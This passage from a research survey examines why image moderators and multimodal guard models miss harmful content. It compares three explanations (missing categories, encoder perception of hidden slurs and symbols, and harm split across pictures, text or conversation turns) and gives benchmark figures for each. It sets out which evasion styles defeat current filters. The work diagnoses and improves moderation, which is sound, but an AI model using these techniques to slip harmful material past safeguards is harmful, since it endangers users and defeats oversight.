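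Qu and colleagues took their 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for the image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They used 158 keywords to search one collection of real-world pictures and one of AI-generated pictures. After they removed the pictures nobody could judge, 4,048 unsafe and 6,098 safe ones remained. The annotators agreed only moderately (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so even an excellent classifier would have disagreed with some of the labels.

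The study reports an F1 score for each classifier in each category. If P is precision and R is recall, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A high score requires both to be high, so flagging everything isn't enough to get one. Averaging the published scores of the classifiers that covered each category gives about 0.77 for shocking content, 0.76 for sexual content, 0.50 for self-harm, 0.43 for harassment and 0.35 for hate.

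The number of harm categories varied widely between classifiers. NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's checker each covered one. Q16 covered nine but not sexual content, so researchers often paired it with NudeNet. None of the five conventional classifiers covered spam. Where a classifier lacked a category, *UnsafeBench* left the cell blank instead of counting a failure. That was fair to the classifiers, but it left out what happens when a picture's harm has no matching category, which is the situation that matters most here.

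The benchmark does show that a classifier can miss harmful pictures even in a category it covers. Q16 had the best score on hate, at only 0.53. Q16 and GPT-4V both covered hate, but they classified the same 58 hateful pictures as safe, including some with an unconcealed swastika tattoo.

A category's name also covers more than its training examples do. Several classifiers trained only on real-world pictures did worse on AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues found that they often missed nudity and violence in an artistic style, although they caught realistic versions. The label "sexual" applied equally to photographs and paintings, but the training set contained mostly photographs. In practice, a classifier flags content that resembles its labelled training examples, which the category name describes only roughly.

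An experiment in *UnsafeBench* supports the explanation from labels. Qu and colleagues took CLIP, the encoder behind most of the conventional classifiers, added 11 small linear layers, one for each category, and trained them on part of the dataset. On the held-out part, the new classifier had an F1 score of 0.859, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. Much of the information needed to recognise these categories must therefore have been in CLIP's embeddings already, and training on the new labels let the classifier use it.

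On five outside datasets its average score fell to 0.752, and on one it scored only 0.365, so what it learned transferred unevenly. The experiment also used overt content, so it doesn't show that an embedding retains a slur made of rooftops and shadows. If the embedding has lost the slur, relabelling can't recover it.

### Missing it in plain sight

Unlike the other explanations, the explanation from labels predicts that a moderator with no category for some kind of content will miss that content even when anyone can see it. Making the writing on the chalkboard larger, or moving it to the middle of the photograph, should make no difference. Hiding the command would be unnecessary for getting the picture past the moderator, though it might still help get it past a person.

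The closest published evidence is *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies pictures that are harmful because of what they help someone do. Examples include a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medication, forged records, and diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow. Unlike pictures with hidden instructions, these conceal nothing and give no orders to a model, and few contain the nudity or gore that moderators usually look for.

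The researchers ran five dedicated safety detectors, all guard models, on 500 such pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and on 200 harmless pictures of the same types.

| Detector, given the picture alone | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |

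ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were practically useless for telling them apart on this test. Llama Guard 4 improved to 43.0% when it also received the prompt used to generate the picture, presumably because the prompt made the harmful purpose more explicit.

Low recall alone doesn't prove that categories are to blame, because the detectors might have misread pictures so full of text and detail. Zhu and colleagues gave a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, a broad safety policy, and it caught 49.8% of the harmful pictures. When they had the same model check the same pictures for specific harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence, recall rose to 80.4%. Neither method raised a false alarm on the 200 harmless pictures. Since the model and the pictures didn't change, misreading can't explain why it caught some pictures only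 the second time. The comparison does favor the second method, because the researchers wrote its questions around the same five functions they had used to design the test. It also doesn't show whether a new category would work as well for instructions addressed to a model.

How much the missing category explains about hidden hate messages depends on the service. OpenAI's moderator gives every picture sent alone a 0 for hate, so it would give a 0 even to a slur painted in large letters on a white wall. Its 0 for a slur hidden in a street scene therefore can't show whether its encoder lost the pattern. Azure does score pictures for hate, so when it passes a hidden slur, something other than a missing category must be the cause.

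## The explanation from perception: the encoder registers the scene, not the pattern

Qu and colleagues ran their 1,571 pictures with hidden hate messages through Microsoft's moderation service for pictures combined with text, which scores content for hate. It flagged about three of them. It flagged 22% of the same slurs and 44% of the same symbols when they were not hidden.

According to the explanation from perception, the fault lies one step earlier, in the vision encoder. If f(x) is the embedding of a picture x, a conventional moderator's score for category i is hᵢ(f(x)), where hᵢ is that category's part of the head. For example, x might be a picture of a snowy village, and x′ a version of it in which the roofs and shadows form a slur. If f(x) = f(x′), the two pictures get identical scores in every category, and no relabelling or retraining of the head can separate them. Real encoders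 rarely produce exactly equal embeddings, but the head will still have trouble detecting the slur if it shifts the embedding much less than a change of weather or camera angle would.

### What an encoder learns from captions

CLIP learned from about 400 million pictures paired with text from the web. Training uses two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, and works on a batch of N pairs at a time. Let uᵢ be the embedding of picture i and vᵢ the embedding of its caption, all scaled to length 1. The loss for picture i is

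Lᵢ = −log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all N captions in the batch, and τ is a small positive number that controls how sharply the loss responds to small differences in similarity. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way. The loss is low when a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from those of the other captions.

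Training therefore rewards the picture encoder for capturing whatever helps to pick the right caption out of the batch. Someone who posts a picture of a village might caption it "village in the snow at dusk", so encoding snow, dusk and houses helps. Encoding a shape formed by the roofs hardly helps, because captions rarely mention such shapes. Qu and colleagues make this argument and add that CLIP's training pictures date from before 2021, when AI-generated pictures of this kind were not yet popular.

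Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a broader version of the case, about vision-language models in general. They write z* for a representation that keeps everything a visual task requires, and z̃ for the visual information that actually reaches the language part of the model. Then

‖z* − z̃‖ ≤ ε_enc + ε_proj

where ε_enc is the loss in the encoder and ε_proj is the loss in the connector between the encoder and the language model. A conventional moderator has no connector, so only the first term applies to it. Gao and colleagues conclude that a model cannot reason its way back, in text, to something that never got through.

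The inequality sets an upper limit on the loss but doesn't show that any loss occurs. The argument that it does occur relies on different pictures ending up with the same representation, as in the village example. This account also fits hidden words imperfectly, because it concerns things that are hard to describe, such as whether two lines cross. A hidden word is easy to describe, but captions don't describe it.

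### Six moderators and nine models

For their test set, Qu and colleagues hid 62 messages (23 slurs and phrases, and 39 images of hate symbols) in 30 kinds of ordinary scene. Three members of the research team independently judged whether the message in each picture was visible, and the majority view decided. Their agreement was good, at 0.78 where 1 is perfect. They knew which messages to look for, so a message they judged visible might not be noticed by someone who wasn't looking for it.

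For moderators without a hate category, the researchers counted any flag as a detection. They separately ran every moderator on pictures that hid harmless digits, which gives a false-alarm rate for this style of picture.

| Moderator | Hidden slurs and phrases flagged | Hidden symbols flagged | Hidden digits flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 20.9% | 24.5% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2% |
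| Google SafeSearch | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Microsoft, pictures with text | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Microsoft, pictures only | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0% |

Q16 did best, but it also flagged 17% of the pictures with harmless digits (last column), so many of its hits may reflect a tendency to flag this style of picture, whatever the picture hides. Visibility made little difference. Q16 flagged 23% of the slurs that annotators had spotted at once and 19% of those they could see only in a blurred or shrunken copy.

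The stronger evidence for the explanation from perception comes from Q16 and Microsoft's multimodal service, which both did far better on the same messages when they were not hidden. The misses of OpenAI's moderator, SafeSearch and Stable Diffusion's checker are weaker evidence, because missing labels explain them just as well.

The nine vision-language models give cleaner evidence. Qu and colleagues asked each model whether a picture contained anything hateful, using three prompts with increasingly plain hints about hidden patterns. Averaged over the three prompts, the highest detection rates were 3.0% for hidden slurs (Gemini 2) and 4.6% for hidden symbols (LLaVA-1.5). A fourth prompt told the models to follow steps a person might take, such as ignoring fine detail and looking for the overall shape. This raised LLaVA-Next's rates to 10.2% for slurs and 9.0% for symbols, but made several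 other models worse. LLaVA-Next also wrongly flagged 9% of the hidden digits as hateful, so it may have flagged the slurs and symbols without recognizing them.

The researchers then asked the models what the pictures concealed, rather than whether they were hateful. GPT-4o, which had recognised every message when it was not hidden, identified about 6% of the hidden ones. Gemini 2 had the best result on the digits, at 9.5%. Neither a policy nor a missing category would stop a model from naming a 7, so the low scores on the digits are hard to explain except as a failure of perception.

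### What is left in the embedding

Researchers can look for the hidden message in the embedding directly. The usual tool is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Because CLIP places pictures and text in one space, we can compare a picture's embedding with that of a phrase describing the scene and with that of the hidden message. If the encoder registered the message strongly, the picture's similarity to the message should be high too.

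Qu and colleagues made this comparison and found that the pictures were closer to the descriptions of their scenes than to their messages. They also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. Pictures of the same scene formed clusters, whatever message they concealed. The team then mapped which parts of a picture CLIP associated with particular words. In a picture of a wrecked building, the map for "truck" highlighted the truck, but the map for the hidden symbol highlighted the wrong places.

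These results show that the scene dominates the embedding, but not that the message is absent from it. In a much simplified example, suppose the picture's embedding is 0.98a + 0.20b, where a is the direction for the village and b, at right angles to a, is the direction for the slur. The embedding's cosine similarity is about 0.98 with the village and 0.20 with the slur, so on a plot it would appear among the other villages. A head trained to measure only the b part could still find the slur.

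A better test is to freeze the encoder and train a new head on it. Qu and colleagues did this with about 3,000 pictures, half with hidden hate messages and half with harmless hidden objects, digits and words, and kept a fifth for testing. With CLIP frozen, a linear head got 62.2% right and prompt learning, the method behind Q16, got 63.7%; guessing would get about 50%. When training could also change CLIP, the figures rose to 82.3% and 93.8%. In *UnsafeBench*, a few small layers on top of a frozen CLIP were enough to recognise overt content, but recognising hidden hate messages required changing the encoder itself.

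Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, got better results from a frozen encoder. They also used Qu and colleagues' pictures, but trained a more elaborate head and gave it a library of known slurs and symbols to match against. Given only the unaltered picture, it reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% (the average of recall and the share of harmless pictures that pass, so guessing gets 50%). The two results aren't directly comparable, since the harmless pictures, the heads and possibly the versions of CLIP differed. Still, 79.5% is too high for an encoder that has lost the message altogether. The pattern seems to survive faintly, in a form that an ordinary moderator's head was never trained to use.

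This makes labels and perception harder to separate as causes. Part of the failure is in the encoder, and training a head on the right examples could fix another part.

The best retrained classifier scored 93.8%, but its performance on ordinary photographs is unknown because all the harmless pictures in its test set also had something hidden in them. Its precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 7% on those pictures. Qu and colleagues also warn that 1,571 hateful pictures may be too few to train a classifier without overfitting. They don't say whether they kept the test messages out of the training set, so some of the 93.8% may come from recognising familiar slurs in new scenes.

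Q16, Stable Diffusion's checker and the LLaVA and CogVLM models all use CLIP as their encoder, so this analysis applies to them fairly directly. The encoders inside the Microsoft, Google and OpenAI services are not public, so it is only a reasonable guess that those services fail for the same reason.

### Blurring the picture first

People who can't make out a hidden word often squint or step back. Qu and colleagues tried the software equivalent and found that blurring the picture, then spreading out its brightness values to increase the contrast, helped most. Without retraining, Q16's recall on hidden messages rose from 0.21 to 0.82 and GPT-4o's from 0.03 to 0.70.

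This is probably the strongest evidence for the explanation from perception. Blurring can't add information to a picture, so the message must already have been in the pixels. GPT-4o must also already have been able to recognize the message as hateful, because only the version of the picture that reached the encoder changed.

*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Fine detail, such as bricks or leaves, has high spatial frequencies, while the broad light and dark areas that form a hidden character have lower ones. The researchers took the fifth of each picture that CLIP attended to most and measured how much of it lay on the character. Nearly all of it did when the character stood on a plain background, but only about 60% did when the character was hidden in a busy one. That share rose to 74% as the researchers filtered out fine detail. They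 found the same trend in Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attention maps are an indirect guide to what a model uses, but the models' accuracy recovered along with their attention to the character.

An obvious objection to blurring as a remedy is that it works because the tester knows there is something to find. Qu and colleagues tried many transformations on pictures that all contained hate messages and reported the one that raised recall most. A moderator that flagged every blurred picture would score 1.00 on that test. The researchers measured false alarms only on unblurred pictures with hidden digits, never on ordinary photographs, blurred or not. An operator therefore can't tell from their results how often Q16 would flag a blurred ordinary photograph, and its 17% false-alarm rate on the unblurred digits isn't encouraging.

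Later work gives the objection some support. Chen and Soydaner applied single fixed filters, including one that smooths away fine detail, to a mixture of hateful pictures and harmless digits. Without further training, no filter got much beyond 60% balanced accuracy. The filters exposed some of the hidden hate but also caused false alarms. The filtered images went to a matching procedure based on CLIP, not to Q16 or GPT-4o, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier figures, but it suggests they may leave out a lot.

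Tu and colleagues measured a different drawback by applying the same blur and contrast adjustment to ordinary pictures and asking a model standard questions about them. Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 9.5% on the SimpleVQA question set and from 70% to 45.5% on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday scenes. A moderator that saw only the blurred copy would presumably miss much of the overt content it now catches.

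A system can avoid the damage by keeping the original picture. Tu and colleagues gave models the original together with three processed copies, and accuracy on those two sets was 46.5% and 71%, about the same as before. Each picture took roughly a third longer to process.

Chen and Soydaner also used several versions, seven in all, and trained their detector to rely on different versions for different pictures. This raised balanced accuracy from 79.5% to 93.2%. The detector found about 96% of the hidden hate and wrongly flagged about 9% of the digits. Most of its misses were faint symbols. It depends on a list of known messages, which platforms can add to, and it did worse on families of symbols absent from its training.

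The objection therefore shows that blurring is not a ready-made fix, but it does not undermine the diagnosis. None of the three studies reports how often a moderator that screens processed copies would flag ordinary uploads, which an operator would need to know before using one.

### Where in the model the failure lies

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, built a second large test, CamHarmTI, with more than 4,500 posts that each pair a picture with text. Each picture contains a word, and the post becomes harmful only when a reader combines that word with the text. In one example, the figures in a family beach scene form a word that turns the post into encouragement of suicide. Like the hate messages, these words are meant for people. Because the harm also depends on combining picture and text, whether a model can read the word is the more useful measure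 here.

Some of the words are spelled out in objects such as shells, some are formed by the arrangement of the whole scene, and some are faint differences in brightness. As a control, the researchers also showed the models the same words in black on white.

| Share of words read | Black on white | Spelled out in objects | Formed by the scene | Faint brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People told to look for a word | – | 97.0% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
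| GPT-4o | 100% | 90.6% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 84.4% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4 | 97.7% | 88.7% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, retrained encoder | – | 97.8% | 89.3% | 76.4% |

Of the 12 models, the small LLaVA-1.5-7B did best on words formed by the scene itself, scoring 2.1%. (The paper's abstract gives that figure for GPT-4o, but its results table lists GPT-4o at 0.3%.) The models did quite well on letters made of shells, so unusual lettering doesn't explain their failure on words formed by the scene.

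The human figures in the table come from four people who each checked 300 posts and knew there was a word to find. A separate group of 114 people judged six posts each, without being told about hidden words. They recognised 64% to 89% of the posts as harmful, depending on the kind of picture and the device. People are much better at this than the models, but they still miss some harmful posts when they aren't looking for hidden words.

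The models' harm classifications are less informative. LLaVA-1.5-13B read 0.4% of the words formed by scenes but classified 39% of those posts as harmful. It can hardly have based those classifications on words it had not read, and without harmless posts for comparison, there is no way to tell how many were correct by chance.

Two findings locate the failure in the encoder. The first is that a larger model did little better. Qwen2.5-VL's 72-billion-parameter version read 0.6% of the words formed by scenes, and its 7-billion-parameter version read 0.5%. The two versions have similar encoders, and the larger one's extra parameters are mostly in the language part.

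The second is a training experiment. Li and colleagues froze the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained only its vision encoder, on 500 posts of each kind. The model then read 89.3% of scene-formed words, up from 0.5%. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 2.1% to 68.1%. Since the language part had not changed, it must already have been able to use the words once the encoder supplied them. Scores on a general test of vision-language ability stayed about the same.

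The researchers then split Qwen's encoder into early, middle and late layers and trained one group at a time. Training the early layers alone worked almost as well as training the whole encoder, while training the middle or late layers alone worked much less well. After training, the early layers responded to larger areas of the picture. This fits the idea that the untrained encoder encodes mainly local detail in its early layers, and that later layers can't recover the larger shape.

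Two other attempts to train models on hidden patterns went badly, so the right training pictures may not be enough. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 pictures with hidden characters. Its accuracy rose only from 11.6% to 22.9% on similar pictures, and from 1.0% to 1.5% on Qu and colleagues' hate messages. *HueManity* (2025) reports that training Gemma-3-4B on characters hidden in dot patterns left its accuracy at 0% and destroyed its ability to read the same characters on a plain background. Both attempts used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and this may partly explain why they did worse than Li and colleagues' retraining. Li and colleagues tested their models on pictures from the same collection they trained on, so their result doesn't show that the skill carries over to other kinds of hidden pattern.

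### Newer models

Most of the models in these two large tests are now old. In March 2026, Tu and colleagues published a test of somewhat newer models on characters and words hidden in realistic scenes. GPT-5.2 read 3.3% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.2%. The same models read between 87% and 95% of the characters on a plain white background. Ten people read 99% of the hidden ones with no time limit, and 60% of a sample when each picture appeared for one second.

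Telling the models that something was hidden and asking them to imagine squinting barely helped, but with the processed copies GPT-5.2 rose to 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57%. The failure therefore lasted at least until the models of late 2025, and it still looked like a failure of perception.

The evidence for late-2026 models is only indirect. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 650 real photographs that mislead people, for example through a trick of perspective. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. But a model does well on this test by seeing through pictures that fool people, which is nearly the reverse of reading a word that people can see.

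*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested general perception in November 2026 with 2,876 questions that people find easy, such as counting objects or following a line. GPT-6 Astra did best, answering 65.6% correctly in at least one of three tries. The score is low partly because the researchers had removed questions that models already answered easily. None of the categories is specifically about hidden patterns. The improvement between models may matter more than the scores themselves, since GPT-6 Astra scored 67% on recognising objects, actions and colours, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38%. With perception improving that fast, the 3% for GPT-5.2 is a poor guide to what a current model can read.

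Moderators change more slowly than assistants. OpenAI's moderator was still the 2024 version in June 2026, so Qu and colleagues' result for it probably still holds. Until now, when a moderator has missed a hidden word, the same weakness has usually kept the assistant from reading it too. A newer assistant might read a word the moderator misses, either unaided or by using its own tools to shrink or blur the picture before looking again.

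## The explanation from combination: the harm is in no single picture

A moderator may recognise everything in a picture, score it correctly, and still let harmful content through. For example, three pictures from Lv and colleagues show scattered pills, an empty bottle, and a man lying down. Together they suggest a suicide by overdose, but a pharmacy could post the pills, a recycling campaign could post the bottle, and almost anyone could post the man. No sensible policy would block any of these pictures alone, so a moderator that passes each one has made no mistake.

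According to the explanation from combination, moderators miss such content because they judge items one at a time, while the harm arises only when someone reads them together. Better perception wouldn't help, since nothing in these pictures is hard to see, unlike a slur formed by rooftops. A longer list of categories wouldn't help with this example either, because OpenAI and Azure already score pictures for self-harm.

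### Why separate scores are not enough

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the items that someone posts together, and let h be the verdict of a careful reviewer, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The items carry combined harm if

h(x₁) = … = h(xₙ) = 0, but h(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1

The items can be several pictures, a picture and a sentence, or the turns of a conversation.

Suppose a moderator gives each picture a self-harm score s(xⱼ) and is right about all of them, so every score is at or below the threshold t. The application then has to turn n scores into one decision. The obvious ways are to take the average or the maximum, but

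average of s(xⱼ) ≤ maximum of s(xⱼ) ≤ t

so neither can exceed the threshold. With scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the average is 0.03 and the maximum 0.04. Lowering the threshold would not help much, as with the chalkboard, because an ordinary holiday album can get the same scores.

Averaging the pictures' scores might still catch harmful sets if every picture in them looked slightly more suspicious than usual, but it can't when the harm depends on how the pictures match. For example, a post might pair a photograph of a medicine with one of an allergy bracelet and recommend the medicine to the bracelet's wearer. Penicillin with a penicillin-allergy bracelet is dangerous, and so is aspirin with an aspirin-allergy bracelet, but swapping the bracelets makes both pairs harmless. If the medicines score a and a′, and their matching bracelets score b and b′, the scores in the two dangerous pairs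 add up to a + b + a′ + b′. The two harmless pairs contain the same four scores, so their total is the same, and no threshold on the average can have both dangerous pairs above it and both harmless pairs below it. Using the maximum score fails too, because if both harmless pairs are below the threshold, all four scores are below it, and so are both dangerous pairs.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, built a test around a simpler case. Asking how to serve the food in a photograph is harmless if the food is fresh and unsafe if it is spoiled, while asking for a description is harmless either way. Each group in the test pairs both a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act, so only one of the four combinations is unsafe. A rule that uses only the picture gives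 the same score to both requests about the hazardous scene, so it can only guess which is unsafe. A rule that uses only the text likewise gives the same score to a request to act in either scene. Neither rule can rank the unsafe combination first in more than half of the groups.

The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on the internal states of a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, after it had processed the picture and request together. The classifiers ranked the unsafe combination first in 95.8% of groups. When the model encoded the picture and request separately and the classifier received the two results side by side, the figure was still 93.0%. With a smaller model, the figures were 93.0% for processing them together and 85.9% for encoding them separately.

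So a system can process the items separately, as long as it bases its decision on a fairly full description of each. An embedding can record that the food is mouldy, but a moderator's list of scores can't, because the violence score is near zero for both fresh and mouldy food.

### Several harmless pictures

To test moderators on combined harm, Lv and colleagues assembled 1,434 unsafe sets of pictures in seven categories: regulated goods, hate and extremism, violence, self-harm, gore, financial crime and sexual content. They made most of the sets with image generators and took others from existing tests of whether models can relate several pictures. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the sets first, and a set got an automatic label only if all three agreed. Two human annotators then reviewed each set independently and settled disagreements by talking with the researchers.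 The test used 287 of the unsafe sets and 287 safe ones.

The four commercial moderators accept only one picture at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a composite. They tested the other models on both the composites and the separate pictures.

| Model | Unsafe sets flagged, pictures separate | Unsafe sets flagged, pictures joined | Safe sets passed, pictures separate | Safe sets passed, pictures joined |
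|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | – | 16.4% | – | 96.5% |
| Baidu | – | 22.0% | – | 96.5% |
| Alibaba | – | 10.5% | – | 95.1% |
| Tencent | – | 30.0% | – | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 58.5% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 64.1% | 67.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0% | 40.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
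| MiShield-8B (Qwen3-VL-8B after training) | 92.0% | 70.0% | 90.2% | 96.9% |

Tencent's moderator caught the most unsafe sets of the four, but it also flagged 17% of the safe sets. Llama Guard 4 caught only 5.6% of the unsafe sets even though it accepts several pictures at once, so a classifier can receive all the pictures without relating them to one another.

The commercial services were not designed for composites, and joining the pictures makes the task harder. On composites, GPT-5.4's recall fell by 17 points and Claude's by 30, although Claude also raised far fewer false alarms. But this added difficulty explains only part of the services' low scores. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model with no special training for the task, had higher recall and fewer false alarms on the same composites than any of the four services.

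Missing categories explain another part of the misses, at least for OpenAI. Its moderator doesn't score pictures for hate, regulated goods or financial crime, and those three categories make up 48% of the unsafe sets. If the test has the same mix, a perfect moderator with OpenAI's categories would catch about 149 of the 287 unsafe sets. OpenAI's moderator caught 47, so even if all of those were in categories it covers, it missed about two-thirds of the sets in those categories.

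Lv and colleagues did not report how the commercial services classified each picture on its own. Their results are therefore consistent with a moderator that classifies every picture correctly but still gets the set wrong, though they don't quite show that this happened. Some of the 47 flags may also have come from a single picture that looked suspicious by itself.

The general-purpose models did much better, though the scores of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini may be slightly inflated because those three models helped label the data.

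Claude caught nearly all the unsafe sets but flagged about a third of the safe ones, while GPT-5.4 missed a quarter of the unsafe sets and flagged only 6% of the safe ones. Even GPT-5.4 sometimes read too much into a set. It inferred an illegal deal from pictures of tickets, an exchange of cash and handwritten records, but the annotators saw hobbyists trading collectibles. A sinister story can connect almost any group of pictures, so a moderator that looks for connections also has to judge which ones are plausible.

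Training helped a great deal. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,294 sets, half of them safe, each with a short written analysis of the important objects, how they relate, and what follows. The resulting model, MiShield-8B, got 91.1% of the test right. Its recall was about twice the original model's, but its false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 10%. In another experiment, they left some categories of harm out of the training data. The trained model still got 86.7% right on those categories, compared with 63.5% for the original, so it had apparently learned something more general than a list of dangerous combinations.

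It is hard to say how much more. Most of the unsafe sets are synthetic, and Lv and colleagues say only that people collected and checked the safe ones. If the two groups differ in style, MiShield may also have learned some of that difference.

Some of the labels are debatable. Annotators labeled one set safe, though it pairs a meat market with anatomical models of organs. They labeled another unsafe, which pairs a butcher's counter with men in lab coats handling mannequins. MiShield got both wrong, as many people might have. When annotators reviewed its verdicts on 200 test sets, they agreed with 88% of them.

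### A harmless picture with a harmless sentence

People usually type something when they upload a picture to an assistant, and the text can supply the missing part of the meaning. For example, someone might send a photograph of a rooftop and write that they have always wondered what falling feels like. This example comes from *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study of 8,187 pairs of real photographs and short texts. Human annotators rated the picture alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material such as a history question about an atrocity, which deserves a careful answer rather than a refusal.

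The researchers gave the same three choices to vision-language models. When the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, the models were right about 90% of the time. When the picture and text were each safe but unsafe together, accuracy ranged from about 20% to 55%, depending on the model. Random guessing would get 33%, so some models did worse than chance, presumably because the two harmless parts led them to choose "safe".

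Unlike Lv and colleagues, Palaskar and colleagues also compared each verdict on a pair with the same model's verdicts on its parts. In 34% of the errors, the model had classified both the picture and the text correctly but still got the pair wrong. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation from combination, but it also shows the explanation's limits, because in the other two-thirds of the errors the model had misclassified at least one part. The 34% includes both harmful pairs classified as safe and safe pairs classified as harmful. The models often classified a pair as harmful because one part looked bad, even when the other part made it educational.

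Telling a model to combine the parts did not reliably help. Instructions to assess the picture, then the text, then the two together raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 45.8% to 54.4% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.3% to 64.3%. On an easier version of the task with only two possible answers, the best of the 17 models reached 74.6%, compared with 91% for individual annotators. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so current models may well do better.

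Those were general models. OpenAI's moderator can also take a picture and a text in one request, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, tested it on pairs whose parts were harmless separately. Some were statements of the sort people post on social networks, and others were prompts for an AI model. The moderator's F1 score on unsafe pairs was below 1% for both, which means it passed practically all of them. GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built the moderator from, classified 75% of the statements and 87.5% of the prompts correctly when the researchers told it to consider picture and text together. (The moderator got 50% on each, as it would by passing everything.)

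GPT-4o had an advantage because Cui and colleagues had used it to help write and check the test. Even so, the comparison suggests that a moderator made from a model can fail to use the model's ability to connect a picture with a sentence. The moderator's labels are probably part of the reason. At least three of the test's seven categories (misinformation, moral violations, and damage to privacy or property) have no equivalent on OpenAI's list, so the moderator had no score for them.

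Cui and colleagues also tested the moderator on openly harmful material. Its F1 score on unsafe items was 86.4% for statements but only 14.8% for prompts, so it works well on posts that say something hateful outright and poorly on harmful requests to a model. Combination can't explain the low score on prompts, because the harm in them was explicit. The moderator seems to have trouble with harmful requests whether or not the harm comes from combination, and a fix aimed only at combined meaning would leave most of that problem unsolved.

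### Harm spread over a conversation

A program that screens each upload separately doesn't take the earlier ones into account, but the assistant uses the whole conversation. Someone can therefore reach a harmful goal by asking a series of innocent questions, some with pictures, without sending any single message that a moderator should block.

For *LLaVAShield* (2025), Huang, Peng and colleagues collected 4,484 such conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and set aside 330 for testing. Judging by their percentages, the user was working towards something harmful in 170 of these. Given the entire conversation, Llama Guard 4 flagged 13 of the 170 (7.7%), GPT-4o flagged 76 (44.7%) and GPT-5-mini flagged 103 (60.6%).

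The researchers' own guard model, LLaVAShield, flagged 156 of the 170 harmful conversations (91.8%) and raised no false alarms on the 160 harmless ones. Before training, its base model had flagged only one harmful conversation. As with MiShield, a fairly small model could learn the task from examples.

OpenAI's moderator accepts only one picture per request, so Huang and colleagues could not give it the users' side of these conversations. They tested it only on the assistant's replies. It caught 23.3% of the unsafe ones, while LLaVAShield caught 87.6%.

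Not all of these conversations meet the strict definition of combined harm. In the paper's main example, the first message includes a picture of an explosive device, which a moderator could reasonably flag on its own. Llama Guard 4's 7.7% may therefore reflect missed warning signs in single messages as well as a failure to connect messages.

The trained models' high scores should also be read with caution. Huang and colleagues generated the harmful conversations with an automated attacker and took most of the harmless ones from an existing collection, so the two could differ in ways unrelated to safety. In *Unimodal Shortcuts*, Zhang and colleagues audited five public tests of safety in context and found that all five could be solved at least partly from the picture alone. In one, simple colour statistics perfectly separated the safe cases from the unsafe ones. Neither LLaVAShield's test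 nor Lv and colleagues' was among the five. Such shortcuts can inflate scores but don't explain low ones, so the untrained moderators' poor results are more reliable than the trained models' good results.

Developers have had few ways to notice the weakness. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares eight earlier safety benchmarks and lists seven as having no cases that split a harmful intent between a harmless picture and a harmless text. It lists the eighth, Huang and colleagues' collection, as covering such cases only partly. A guard model can therefore score well on most of these benchmarks without having to connect a picture with its text.

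The same failure appears in video. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) reports that even the strongest models often correctly judge the parts of a video, whether separate segments or the pictures and the sound, but miss the harm in the whole.

### From implied meanings to instructions

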